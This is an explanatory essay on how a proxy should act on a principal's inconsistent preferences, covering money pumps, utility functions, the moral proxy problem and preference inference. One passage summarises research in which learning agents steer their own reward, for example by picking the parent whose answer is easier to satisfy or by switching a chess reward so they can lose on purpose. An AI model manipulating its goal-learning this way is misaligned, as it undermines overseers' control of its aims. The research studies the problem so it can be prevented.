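Sugden argues that a proxy must be consistent even where the principal need not be. He is discussing surveys in which members of the public compare states of health so that a health service can decide what to fund. Respondents often reverse their answers when the same choice is framed differently. Sugden imagines an interviewer asking one respondent to reconsider. The respondent replies that she has no firm preference between the two options, that which one she leans towards depends on the frame, and that she sees no need to change either answer.

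Sugden thinks expected utility theory gives the interviewer no good response. The theory describes how a rational person's choices fit together, and many different rankings satisfy it, so the interviewer can't use it to show the respondent which of her answers is mistaken. Sugden thinks money pumps don't help either. They show what happens to people who consistently act on preferences that violate the axioms, but the respondent has said only that she has no settled preference. On this view, a private citizen is entitled to take one choice at a time and act on whatever seems important to her at that moment.

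Public officials are in a different position because they are responsible to the citizens for whom they act. Citizens can reasonably expect an official to give consistent justifications for his decisions. Welfare economists assume that these justifications should refer to how well off each citizen will be. The official therefore needs a consistent account of each citizen's welfare, and if he accepts expected utility theory as the right standard for his own decisions, that account has to satisfy the theory's axioms. Sugden describes the policy-makers as the ones who need help, and an official can build this account without claiming that any citizen has made an error.

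The same reasoning can apply to professionals people hire to make difficult decisions. A client may expect a financial adviser to work from a consistent model of her long-term interests and attitude to risk, even if she has little idea what that model would look like.

A proxy who is accountable for its choices has a reason to be consistent even when consistency would save no money. Suppose a health service has funded a treatment for one patient and refused a cheaper and equally effective one to another, and it is now too late to move the money. The second patient can still ask why, and it would not be acceptable for the service to answer that it happened to describe the two cases differently.

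This doesn't yet show that the proxy needs a utility function. An official who allocates scarce treatment by lottery, or by time on a waiting list, can justify every decision consistently without measuring anyone's welfare. Sugden reaches expected utility only by assuming that the official already accepts it. His preferred approach avoids ranking outcomes. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) explains that Sugden addresses his recommendations to each citizen instead of to a planner, and counts a citizen as better off when she gains options without losing any. This works well for someone who will choose for herself, but it doesn't help the friend abroad, who has asked someone else to choose.

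### Should the proxy simply obey?

The proxy who paid for the three swaps did not follow all of the friend's preferences. She would also rather have kept the €600, and since that preference conflicts with the other three, nobody can obey them all. The proxy chose to follow her answers about pairs of flats and ignore her preference for keeping the money, so she is not solely to blame for the result. It would be different if she had looked at the whole series of swaps and ordered it anyway, because the proxy would then have a clear instruction.

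She might have a good reason to order it if she enjoyed the changes. Someone who trades for herself knows whether she enjoys them, but a proxy can't find out from her answers about pairs of flats. The proxy has to ask whether she would pay €600 to hold each lease in turn and end up with the first one. She would almost certainly say no, since she is abroad and will never visit D or E.

The proxy could also decline every trade. This keeps the €600 safe, but it is still a choice on her behalf. She keeps a flat she likes less than D only because the proxy happened to start with it. A health service can't avoid choosing either, because if it refuses to pay for a drug, the money goes to other care or sits idle while patients wait.

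The renter in the previous section avoids the pump by remembering which flats she has held, but this requires one person who sees all the trades. In a large institution, one office may approve drugs while others cut clinics. Even if each office is consistent, together they can waste money, as the married couple did with their flats. They can avoid this without consulting one another if they all use the same price per QALY.

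### The moral proxy problem

A further difficulty can arise for proxies who make many decisions, even if every principal is consistent. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma discusses machines such as self-driving cars and nursing robots, which make decisions for people but can't bear moral responsibility themselves. She asks whose proxies they are. They might stand in for *low-level agents*, such as drivers, who would otherwise have faced each choice themselves, or for *high-level agents*, such as designers and regulators, who can control how thousands of machines will choose. Thoma calls this question the *moral proxy problem*.

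If a choice is reasonable from one perspective, one might expect it to be reasonable from the other. Thoma argues that this fails when there is risk, and a simple bet shows why. A coin toss wins €200 on heads and loses €100 on tails. The average gain is €50, but a cautious person may well refuse, since half the time she would end up €100 poorer. Now suppose a proxy has to accept or refuse a whole series of these bets, each on a separate toss. If h of the n tosses come up heads, the total is

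200h − 100(n − h) = 300h − 100n,

so the series loses money only if fewer than a third of the tosses come up heads.

| Number of bets | Average total gain | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €50 | 50% |
| 10 | €500 | 17% |
| 100 | €5,000 | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | €50,000 | less than one in a billion |

Thoma's main example has the same structure, with lives in place of money. A rescue centre can save one person for certain or take an even chance of saving three. Compared with the safe option, the risky one saves either two more people or one fewer. Thoma thinks a human coordinator who faces this choice once could reasonably play safe. But someone who settles a hundred such choices at once would save 100 people by always playing safe, and 150 on average by always taking the risk. Always taking the risk has the same 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100.

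In another of her examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing someone at the roadside, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Some drivers would stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. A designer who followed these drivers' preference and programmed every car to stay in lane would almost certainly cause more deaths than one who programmed them to change lanes, even though no driver's preferences were inconsistent.

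Expected utility theory is hard to reconcile with one person refusing a single bet but accepting a hundred, as the economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1963. If she would refuse the last bet however the earlier ones had gone, then she prefers ninety-nine bets to a hundred, ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to none. Thoma avoids this problem because the two choices in her example belong to different agents, and the driver never faces the whole series.

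The high-level argument depends on the bets being independent, as Thoma assumes. If a hundred cars share a faulty sensor, they may all make the same mistake on the same foggy morning. The designer then faces something closer to a single bet with €10,000 to lose than to a hundred bets with €100 to lose on each, so repetition gives little protection.

Who receives the gains also matters. If a hundred people each entrust one bet to the same proxy and agree to share the winnings equally, each will receive between €20 and €80 about 96% of the time. Even cautious people would probably accept that. But people can't share out lives this way. Someone who dies because a risky rescue failed gets nothing from the rescues that succeeded elsewhere. Thoma similarly argues that when a designer imposes the risky rule, each user's own odds stay the same, so a cautious user has no reason to endorse it.

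Thoma sees serious drawbacks to both approaches. If designers follow users, they respect reasonable disagreement about risk, and users don't have to live with choices they would have rejected. If designers take the high-level view, they get better results overall and acknowledge that they are settling thousands of cases at once, but they also take control of choices that people used to make for themselves. Thoma doesn't think a compromise can avoid the problem, because users and regulators would first have to agree on whether they are negotiating about one case or thousands.

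Human decision-makers can face this problem too. The friend's proxy can be as cautious as she is because the proxy is renting only one flat. A health service would face the same problem as the car designer if it copied each patient's caution into all its funding decisions.

### Why build a utility function?

A proxy has to resolve the principal's conflicting answers to avoid sure losses and justify decisions consistently, but a simple ranking may be enough. If the friend's proxy ranks the three flats in any order and sticks to it, the letting agent can't charge her for a series of swaps that ends with the flat she started with. A proxy who faces risk needs a utility function in which the size of the gaps between options matters, and a proxy may also need one for cases that nobody has asked the principal about.

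Such cases are normal for a health service. Its surveys cover a few general states of health, but it has to choose between treatments for particular diseases, mostly for people who weren't surveyed. Sugden points out that the survey questions differ far more from these decisions than from one another, and that only a theoretical model can connect the two. The friend's proxy has the same problem on a smaller scale if a fourth flat comes up, with medium size, commute and distance from nature. The proxy can't tell from her three answers how it ranks. If the proxy has worked out how much extra commuting she would accept for more space or for being nearer to nature, the proxy can rank the new flat without calling her.

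When a proxy fills gaps in this way, the proxy's own values can influence the choice. Thoma notes that writers on consumer choice tend to assume shoppers really prefer the healthier snack, even when the shoppers' own wishes would support either choice.

A proxy with many principals also has to compare their gains and losses, which their separate utility functions don't allow. Health economists commonly give death the value 0 and full health the value 1 for everyone, so that officials can compare a hip replacement for one patient with dialysis for another. Officials who use this scale are choosing to count a year of full health equally for everyone, a choice they can't derive from patients' answers.

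## How does a fixed utility function prevent sure losses?

Suppose the proxy stops looking up the friend's answers pair by pair and instead gives each flat a number: 10 for C, 12 for D and 11 for E. The proxy also values money at, say, €300 a point, and accepts a swap only if it gains more points than the fee is worth. The letting agent's €200 fee is worth two thirds of a point.

The agent makes his three offers again. Moving from C to D gains 2 points, so the proxy pays. Moving from D to E would lose 1 point and moving from D back to C would lose 2, so the proxy would refuse both moves even if they were free. The agent has collected one fee, and the friend has the flat with the highest number, so the proxy will not pay for another move.

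Going through E first would earn him nothing extra. The steps from C to E and from E to D each gain 1 point, so he can charge almost €300 for each. The total is the same as he could charge for moving her straight from C to D, almost €600.

### Why the gains cancel

Write u(X) for the number given to flat X, and suppose the proxy accepts a series of swaps from X₀ to X₁, then to X₂, and so on up to Xₙ. If the fees, measured in points, are f₁, f₂, … , fₙ, then each accepted swap satisfies

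u(Xᵢ) − u(Xᵢ₋₁) > fᵢ.

When we add these up, every flat in the middle of the series appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is

u(Xₙ) − u(X₀) > f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ.

If the series ends at the flat where it began, the left side is zero, so the fees would have to total less than zero, which is impossible when fees are positive. For the three flats, the gains around the cycle are (12 − 10) + (11 − 12) + (10 − 11) = 0, so the gain from at least one swap must be smaller than its fee, and the proxy will refuse that swap.

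The proof doesn't depend on the particular numbers or the order of the offers, and the proxy doesn't have to foresee later offers or remember earlier ones. The proof does assume that €300 is always worth one point, which may fail as the friend's account runs down. If it does, the proxy can instead give a number to each combination of flat and bank balance. Every accepted swap has to raise that number, and "C with €600 less" has a lower number than "C", so no series of accepted swaps leads from "C" to "C with €600 less". Conversely, *Money pumping* shows that someone who satisfies the other axioms is immune to a "strong" money pump only if her strict preferences are transitive.

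The proof covers only finite series of swaps. Gustafsson describes a dealer who pays a little more for each swap in an infinite series, but takes everything back and charges a fee if the other person never stops. The other person gains from each swap but loses by accepting them all. Gustafsson argues that a person with foresight would not accept them all.

### Bets and probabilities

The same kind of addition can rule out sure losses from bets. Suppose someone's probabilities for the possible states of the world obey the axioms, and she accepts a bet only if its expected value is zero or more. The expected value of a package of bets is the sum of the bets' expected values, so any package she accepts also has an expected value of zero or more. A package that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value, because an average of negative numbers is negative, so she will never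 accept bets that together form one. For example, if she puts rain at 60% and a dry day at 40%, she will pay at most €0.60 and €0.40 for the two €1 tickets, or €1 in total, and one of them always pays €1.

This extends the theorem of Lehman and Kemeny from fair bets to favourable ones, and like theirs it covers only finite sets of bets.

Her probabilities also have to change in the right way when she learns something. Suppose she thinks tonight's forecast is equally likely to be good or bad, and that rain is 60% likely if it's bad. But when she hears a bad forecast, she will put rain at only 40%. A bookmaker sells her two tickets this afternoon. One costs €6 and pays €10 if it rains, with her money back if the forecast is good. The other costs €1 and pays €2 if the forecast is bad. If the forecast is good, she loses €1 on the second ticket. If it's bad, she gains €1 on the second ticket but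 loses €2 on the first, because the bookmaker buys it back for €4, which she now considers a fair price. Either way she is €1 poorer. David Lewis devised the general version of this argument. It supports the rule called *conditionalization*, under which her probability for rain after hearing a bad forecast should equal the probability she previously gave to rain if the forecast was bad.

If someone follows this rule, her expected utility today equals the average of the expected utilities she might have tomorrow. Any trade that looks good to her tomorrow therefore also counts as a gain when judged today, so she can't accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off in every state.

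A fixed utility function also stops the pump with the two lottery tickets. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $3 million a utility of 1 and $1 million a utility of x. Before the die is rolled, the risky ticket is better if ⅓ > ⅔x, that is, if x < ½. After a roll of 1 to 4, the safe ticket is better if x > ½. Since x can't be both below and above ½, the exploiter can't sell her the risky ticket first and the safe one afterwards.

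### Why large bets have to be judged together

The result for bets measures losses in money, while a proxy should care about utility. The difference hardly matters when the stakes are small, because each euro is worth about as much as the last. When the stakes are large, a person with coherent probabilities and a consistent utility function can still lose money for certain if she judges each bet separately.

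Suppose she is stranded at night with €12, and the last train home costs €22. Someone offers her a bet on a coin toss that wins €10 on heads and loses €12 on tails. The bet loses €1 on average, but she sensibly accepts because it gives her an even chance of getting home. Someone else then offers her a bet on the same toss that wins €10 on tails and loses €12 on heads. If she judges this bet as if she had €12 and no other bet, it looks just as good as the first. But if she takes both, she ends up with €10 however the coin lands, so she is certain to lose €2 and miss the train.

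She would have refused the second bet if she had considered it together with the first, because it reduces her chance of getting home from one half to zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a milder case, in which someone has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. This person would accept either of two $2 wagers but not both, because she might then have to walk. A proxy who handles a principal's investments or insurance should therefore compare the principal's whole position before and after each decision.

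### A consistent function can be wrong

The friend said she preferred D to C, E to D, and C to E. Assigning 10 to C, 12 to D and 11 to E keeps the first preference and overrides the other two. The proxy could override just one, her preference for E over D, by giving C 11 and E 10 instead. Of the six possible rankings of the flats, three override one of her preferences and three override two, and all six stop the money pump.

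Ranking the flats by the colour of their front doors would also prevent sure losses. A proxy that used this ranking would never pay to go round in a circle of trades, but it might leave the friend for years in a flat she dislikes. It could also overpay on a single trade. If living in D instead of C is worth €100 to her but the proxy's function values it at €600, the agent can sell her the move for €500. She then loses €400 of value, twice what a single €200 fee would cost her. The proof limits the fees to the value the function assigns to the moves, so how well it protects her depends on how accurately the function reflects what the moves are worth to her.

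### Asking again

The proof also assumes that the proxy uses the same function throughout. Suppose the proxy instead asks the friend about the flats before every trade and builds a new function from her answers. The letting agent suggests a question focused on the commute, and the resulting function gives C 10 and D 12. After the proxy pays to move her from C to D, the agent suggests a question focused on nature, and the next function gives C 12 and D 10. Each function is consistent, and each swap gains 2 points by the function then in use. But the gains no longer cancel, because [u₁(D) − u₁(C)] + [u₂(C) − u₂(D)] = 4. The agent can charge almost €1,200 for moving her to D and back, then reword the question and do it again.

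The proxy can still revise its function when it learns something new about the flats or the friend's life. If she calls to say she has taken a job next door to C, paying to move her back is money well spent. Rewording a question doesn't provide such information. Before the first trade, the proxy could ask about both the commute and nature and decide how to combine the answers. If it can predict which way a reworded question will shift its estimate, the estimate should already allow for that.

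A proxy that chooses its own questions creates a further danger. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study artificial agents that learn what to aim for while they are already acting on it. In their main example, a child is unsure whether to aim at being a banker or a doctor, and will adopt whichever career a parent names. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Success in banking is worth 10 and success in medicine only 1, and asking the mother costs 1 whichever career is right:

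| | Value if banking is the right aim | Value if medicine is the right aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better in both columns, but the child expects to be a banker if it asks the mother and a doctor if it asks the father. It therefore compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother. The child accepts a sure loss by every standard it might adopt because asking the mother leads it to adopt the standard that is easier to satisfy.

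Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid where they could ask a parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to ask neither and went straight for the money while its aim was still an even mixture of the two careers. It scored 4.9 by that mixture but −0.1 by the aim both parents would have given it, under which it could have scored 0.9.

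Their remedy is to make the function depend only on facts that the agent can't influence. For example, an agent might have to follow instructions that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, but not instructions that will be put there in an hour, since the agent could write those itself. A weaker condition requires only that no action shifts the expected result of the learning. They prove that this rules out a sure loss on every candidate function, but it still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, there is an even chance that the reward will depend on a white victory, but after the switch the agent only has to lose on purpose, which is much easier.

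Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer it. A human proxy paid on commission could similarly steer the choice by asking about size, knowing that this will favour the most expensive flat. A proxy therefore has to decide a lot in advance, which makes early mistakes harder to correct.

The form of the questions can affect the answers even when nobody is trying to influence them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects to surveys that make people choose between every pair of options, without letting them say that they can't compare two of them. A fully rational person can then seem irrational, because her forced answers may be inconsistent. If a proxy builds a utility function from such answers and never revises it, nobody can money-pump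 the principal, but the proxy will act on preferences she stated only because the survey required an answer.

### Leaving gaps in the ranking

Whether the proxy could leave such gaps open depends on whether incomplete preferences also lead to sure losses. *There are no coherence theorems* describes someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. She still can't choose when a dollar is added to the egg, so she has a gap in her preferences rather than indifference. Suppose she starts with the egg and the dollar, and a dealer offers her the album for both. She has no preference between the two options, so she may accept. He then offers her the egg alone for the album, and she may accept that too. She would then have the egg without the dollar, although she could have kept both.

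Her preferences allow these trades but don't require them. She might keep the album, and the dealer would then have given it up for an egg and a dollar, which he may not want. Gustafsson therefore constructs a pump that relies on caution. She starts with the egg, and the dealer makes up to four offers, any of which ends the dealing if she accepts:

1. She pays $1 and keeps the egg.
2. She pays $2 and keeps the egg.
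3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1.

If she reaches offer 4, she might accept it or keep the egg. Refusing the album at offer 3 could therefore leave her with the album and $1 less, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album, so if she is cautious, she takes the album. This means that at offer 2 she is choosing between the egg with $2 less and the album, and might choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her with the egg and $2 less, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg with $1 less. So she accepts offer 1 and pays $1, though she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

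She can avoid both pumps by remembering what she has turned down and never accepting anything she considers worse. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, she won't accept the egg alone. In the longer pump, after refusing the album, she won't pay a dollar for it at the next offer, so she loses nothing by refusing. Under the *Caprice Rule*, which generalises this policy, she rejects any plan if another available plan leads to something she prefers, and picks freely among the rest.

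The Caprice Rule is more useful than a policy of trading only for something strictly better, though both stop the dealer from taking her dollar. Suppose she starts with the egg alone and knows that the dealer will give her the album for it, and then give her the egg and a dollar for the album. Under the stricter policy, she refuses the first swap and misses a free dollar. The Caprice Rule rules out ending with the egg alone, because she knows she could have the dollar as well.

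Gustafsson objects that an option the agent has already turned down shouldn't affect what she does now, since she can no longer have it. But unlike resolute choice, the Caprice Rule never makes her act against a preference. *There are no coherence theorems* shows this assuming that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. Past refusals only affect her choice between options that she doesn't rank. Gustafsson's objection is weaker still for a proxy, since the principal can reasonably complain if the proxy's decisions have cost her a dollar for nothing.

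The Caprice Rule can't help the friend with the three flats. Once she has held C, D and E in turn, she considers each of them worse than another she has turned down, so the rule rejects all three. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* identifies the condition she violates, which is that no cycle of preferences contains a strict one. Preferences that meet this condition can have gaps and still fit inside some complete, transitive ranking. The article proves that a person who meets it and chooses among whole plans by a similar rule avoids both sure losses and sure missed gains, even under uncertainty.

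According to the same article, such a person needn't end up with complete preferences, even though every choice between unranked options seems to commit her. Its example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water, and it could just as well have gone the other way.

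### Does the proxy need a complete function?

A proxy can also avoid the pump by following a fixed plan. The friend might tell the proxy to move her to D and then accept nothing else until she returns. Gustafsson objected that resolute choice may require a person to act against her own preference, but a proxy who carries out an instruction has no such preference to overcome. However, the plan may not cover everything that happens. If the heating in D fails and the landlord offers E for free, the proxy must still refuse, and the friend stays in D without heating.

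A limit on trading reduces the loss without removing its cause. If the friend allows three moves a year, the letting agent can still take €600 from her every year. Refusing all trades stops him, but the proxy would then also refuse a flat next door to C, identical except for a lower rent, which she would prefer on any view of her wishes.

Since these alternatives exist, the proof about fixed functions can't show that a proxy must have one. *On money pumps* also shows that behaviour can be safe from pumps without meeting any of the standard consistency conditions. But the proxy does need something that carries over from one choice to the next, such as a set of numbers, a plan or a record of refused options. If it bases each choice only on the principal's latest answer, anyone who controls the order or wording of the questions can charge her again.

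A fixed function needs no record of past refusals, so separate offices of a health service can coordinate just by sharing a price per QALY. To follow the Caprice Rule, they would have to check every refusal any of them had made. But with a fixed function, the service has to assign numbers even where patients have no view. A proxy renting a single flat for a friend can more easily keep a list of refusals, so the proxy has less reason to fill gaps the friend has left open, but still has to break the cycle in her preferences.

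## How can a proxy know what another person wants?

The friend's proxy has to break the cycle in her preferences, and should do so in the way that suits her. To do that, the proxy needs some idea of how much she cares about space, commuting and nature. The proxy can't observe this directly and has to infer it from what she says and does, which many combinations of beliefs and desires could have produced.

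Suppose she would pay up to €500 to avoid a flat by the river that might flood this year. She might think a flood has a 10% chance of happening and would be as bad as losing €5,000, or that it has a 1% chance and would be as bad as losing €50,000. Her choice fits either, since both multiply out to €500. But a proxy who learns that the true chance is 5% should pay up to €250 to avoid the flat in the first case and up to €2,500 in the second.

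The proxy could learn how likely she thinks a flood is by offering her bets on it, but only if she bets sensibly. If she is like the ticket buyer, who thought rain and a dry day were both 60% likely, no single probability explains her bets. To work out what she wants, the proxy has to assume something about how well she thinks.

### Charity and the intentional stance

Donald Davidson, who helped write the paper about Mr S., later asked how anyone could understand a stranger without knowing in advance what the stranger believes, wants or means. He called this task *radical interpretation*. His answer was a *principle of charity*, which requires the interpreter to assume that the stranger is mostly right about plain matters and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. Davidson meant this as a condition for understanding the stranger, not as kindness, because if she might be wrong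 about everything, nothing she said or did would be evidence of what she meant.

For Davidson, attributing an attitude to someone is correct if the attribution belongs to the interpretation that makes the best overall sense of what the person says and does. He thought an interpreter who knew all the evidence could learn everything about the person's attitudes. If two interpretations do equally well, choosing between them is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. He also doubted that anything could clearly convince us that someone had cyclic preferences at a single time, because we can attribute one preference only against a background of coherent ones. The response-time experiments described earlier count against a strong version of this claim, but a small cycle among otherwise coherent preferences is compatible with his general view.

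In 1974, David Lewis asked how the physical facts about an imaginary man called Karl, if we knew them all, would settle what he believes and wants. Under Lewis's principle of charity, we should take Karl to believe and want what he ought to, given his evidence and upbringing, which is roughly what we would believe and want in his place. A separate principle requires that these beliefs and desires make sense of his behaviour. An attribution is correct if, given the physical facts, it satisfies such principles better than any rival.

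Making sense of behaviour is too weak a test by itself. We could explain why the friend prefers flat D to C by supposing she loves damp and believes D is damp. Lewis's principle of charity rules this out, because nothing in her life would have given her that desire or belief.

Daniel Dennett treats attributing beliefs and desires as a method of prediction, which he calls the *intentional stance*. We assume that something is a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. This works well for people and chess computers, and in a minimal way for thermostats. On Dennett's view, something has beliefs and desires if this method reliably predicts its behaviour. When two attributions predict equally well, there may be no deeper fact about which is right.

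However, a proxy needs more than predictions. A woman who smokes every day and says she wishes she could stop may want to smoke and say otherwise to please her family, or she may want to stop and keep giving in. Both explanations can lead to the same predictions about everything she will say and do, but they imply opposite answers about whether a proxy should keep cigarettes in the house.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

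Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state this problem mathematically. They describe a person by two things nobody can observe. One is a *reward function* R, which gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The other is a *planner* p, a decision procedure that turns a reward function into a *policy* π = p(R), a list of what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all her rationality and biases.

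They then suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching her longer would add nothing. Even so, for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p maps R to π. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π does this, since p(R) = π for every R.

Three pairs of this kind are especially simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them *degenerate*:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
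|---|---|---|
| Produces π whatever the reward | 0 for every action | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does the worst thing possible |

All three pairs fit the friend's answers about the flats. Even the pair that treats her as never making mistakes fits her cycle, because its reward function scores each choice in its situation rather than each flat. Taking D scores 1 when the alternative is C and 0 when the alternative is E. A proxy that maximised this reward function would make exactly the choices she made, and so would pay the letting agent again.

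A fourth pair is more troubling because it starts from a sensible explanation. Suppose she wants space and short journeys and usually pursues them well, with a few lapses. We can reverse the reward function, so that she hates space and short journeys, and also reverse the planner, so that given any reward function it does what the old planner would have done given the negative of that function. The two reversals cancel, so the policy is the same, but her sensible choices now count as mistakes and her lapses as accidental successes.

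If the proxy can't rule out the reversed function, it can't protect her from a large loss. Suppose her true reward function gives the three flats 10, 6 and 0, on an arbitrary scale, and the proxy takes the flat worth 6. It falls 4 short of the best. If the reversed function is the true one, the flats are worth −10, −6 and 0, and the proxy falls 6 short. Whichever flat the proxy takes, the two shortfalls add up to 10, the largest possible loss, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

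### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Any pair that fits the policy can reproduce it with one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three degenerate pairs consists of the policy and a few short instructions, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

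The reversed pair is only two minus signs longer than the sensible pair, so simplicity can't separate those two either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but the reversed pair and other artificial pairs would still pass.

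Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record which of her actions were mistakes and how bad each was. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of one person's preferences would have to specify how far this effect distorted each of her purchases, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Her behaviour doesn't settle these questions, and people judge them differently. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais choices in 1974, the respondents disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

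Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this last step is a conjecture. Their other results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description. But the argument about the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if sensible explanations turned out to be simple, their opposites would be almost equally simple.

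### What the proxy has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting rationally. People read one another's wishes every day and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, being angry is bad, and moral values matter more than tastes. Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too long to write by hand. Armstrong has also proposed a method that uses such assumptions to combine a person's partial preferences.

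Davidson's and Lewis's principles of charity are also normative assumptions. They rule out the reversed pair because it implies that the friend gets nearly everything wrong. But they help less in choosing among moderate accounts of her. One account might treat her preference for C over E as the mistake and another might blame her preference for E over D, but both make her mostly sensible.

Asking her what she wants doesn't avoid the problem in principle, because her answers are part of her behaviour. A planner that makes her do the opposite of what she wants can also make her say the opposite. In practice, almost everyone would readily assume that she usually means what she says. That assumption lets a proxy learn much of what she wants, and it fails only where her statements conflict with each other or with what she does.

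The theorem covers only what an observer can learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but her action is the same under both. If we could inspect her reasoning and found that it used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, that would suggest she wants the money. But we would still have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

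Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of David Hume's thesis that no statement about what is implies a statement about what ought to be. The comparison is a little loose, because what a person wants is a fact about her, and someone could be wrong about it. The theorem shows that we can't identify the right account of her from her behaviour and simplicity alone, which doesn't mean that every account is equally good.

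### Inferring preferences and mistakes together

A proxy can learn a good deal from a person's choices if it makes some assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a computer model that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases at the same time. The model allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. In the paper's simplest example, a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. A person who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $110/2 = $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days ($110/32 ≈ $3.44) to $100 in 30 days ($100/31 ≈ $3.23). On day 30, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

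In the model, people walk around a small map looking for lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it leads past a doughnut shop, and she ends up there instead. Another branch of the same shop was nearer to where she started, so her route was poor whichever food she preferred. It makes sense if she set out for the café without foreseeing that she would give in to temptation. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop, as someone who foresaw the temptation would.

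Evans and colleagues start with a range of possible people, who differ in their preferences, beliefs, discounting and tendency to make random errors. They then use Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each from the observed choices. In one test, someone goes to the doughnut shop on two days out of three and takes the long route to the café on the other. Using a model without temptation, they infer that the person prefers doughnuts and went to the café by random error. They find a 59% probability that the person prefers the café when they use the full model.

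They also asked human volunteers to interpret the same walks. When 120 volunteers knew that the walker had accurate information and had chosen the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Other volunteers, who didn't have this background, wrote their own explanations and more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer branch, or a simple preference for one branch. For each walk, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the model rated highest.

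The evidence is weaker for the case where the person chose doughnuts more often. Of 50 volunteers, 54% thought this person preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points, so the volunteers may have been evenly split. Agreement with volunteers is also a limited test, because the model and the volunteers could both be wrong. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

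Their method assumes from the start what kinds of mistakes people make, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule it out. It treats the temptation of the doughnut as a bias and the person's undiscounted preference as the real one. Someone who thinks the point of lunch is to enjoy it now could reasonably object.

Even with a correct model of a bias, the proxy may also learn little about what the person wants. Suppose the proxy rightly assumes that the friend picks whichever flat has more advantages. The proxy could then have predicted her three answers from the listings, which show how the flats rank on size, commute and nature. Her answers therefore contain no information about how much more one of these matters to her than another.

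### Attributing utility functions to physical systems

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, begins one step further back, without assuming that anyone has already picked out the agents. The setting is a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that change state according to a fixed rule. Nothing in the grid carries a label saying that it is a person or has a goal. Oesterheld asks how strongly we should attribute a given utility function u to a given pattern of cells, s, and again uses Bayes' theorem:

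P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

Here P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put that pattern there. P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions, and P(s) is the overall probability of the pattern. If a pattern promotes some outcome unusually well, the corresponding utility function scores highly, but it doesn't if almost any pattern would have promoted that outcome. For example, disorder increases around nearly everything, so we shouldn't conclude that a rock wants disorder.

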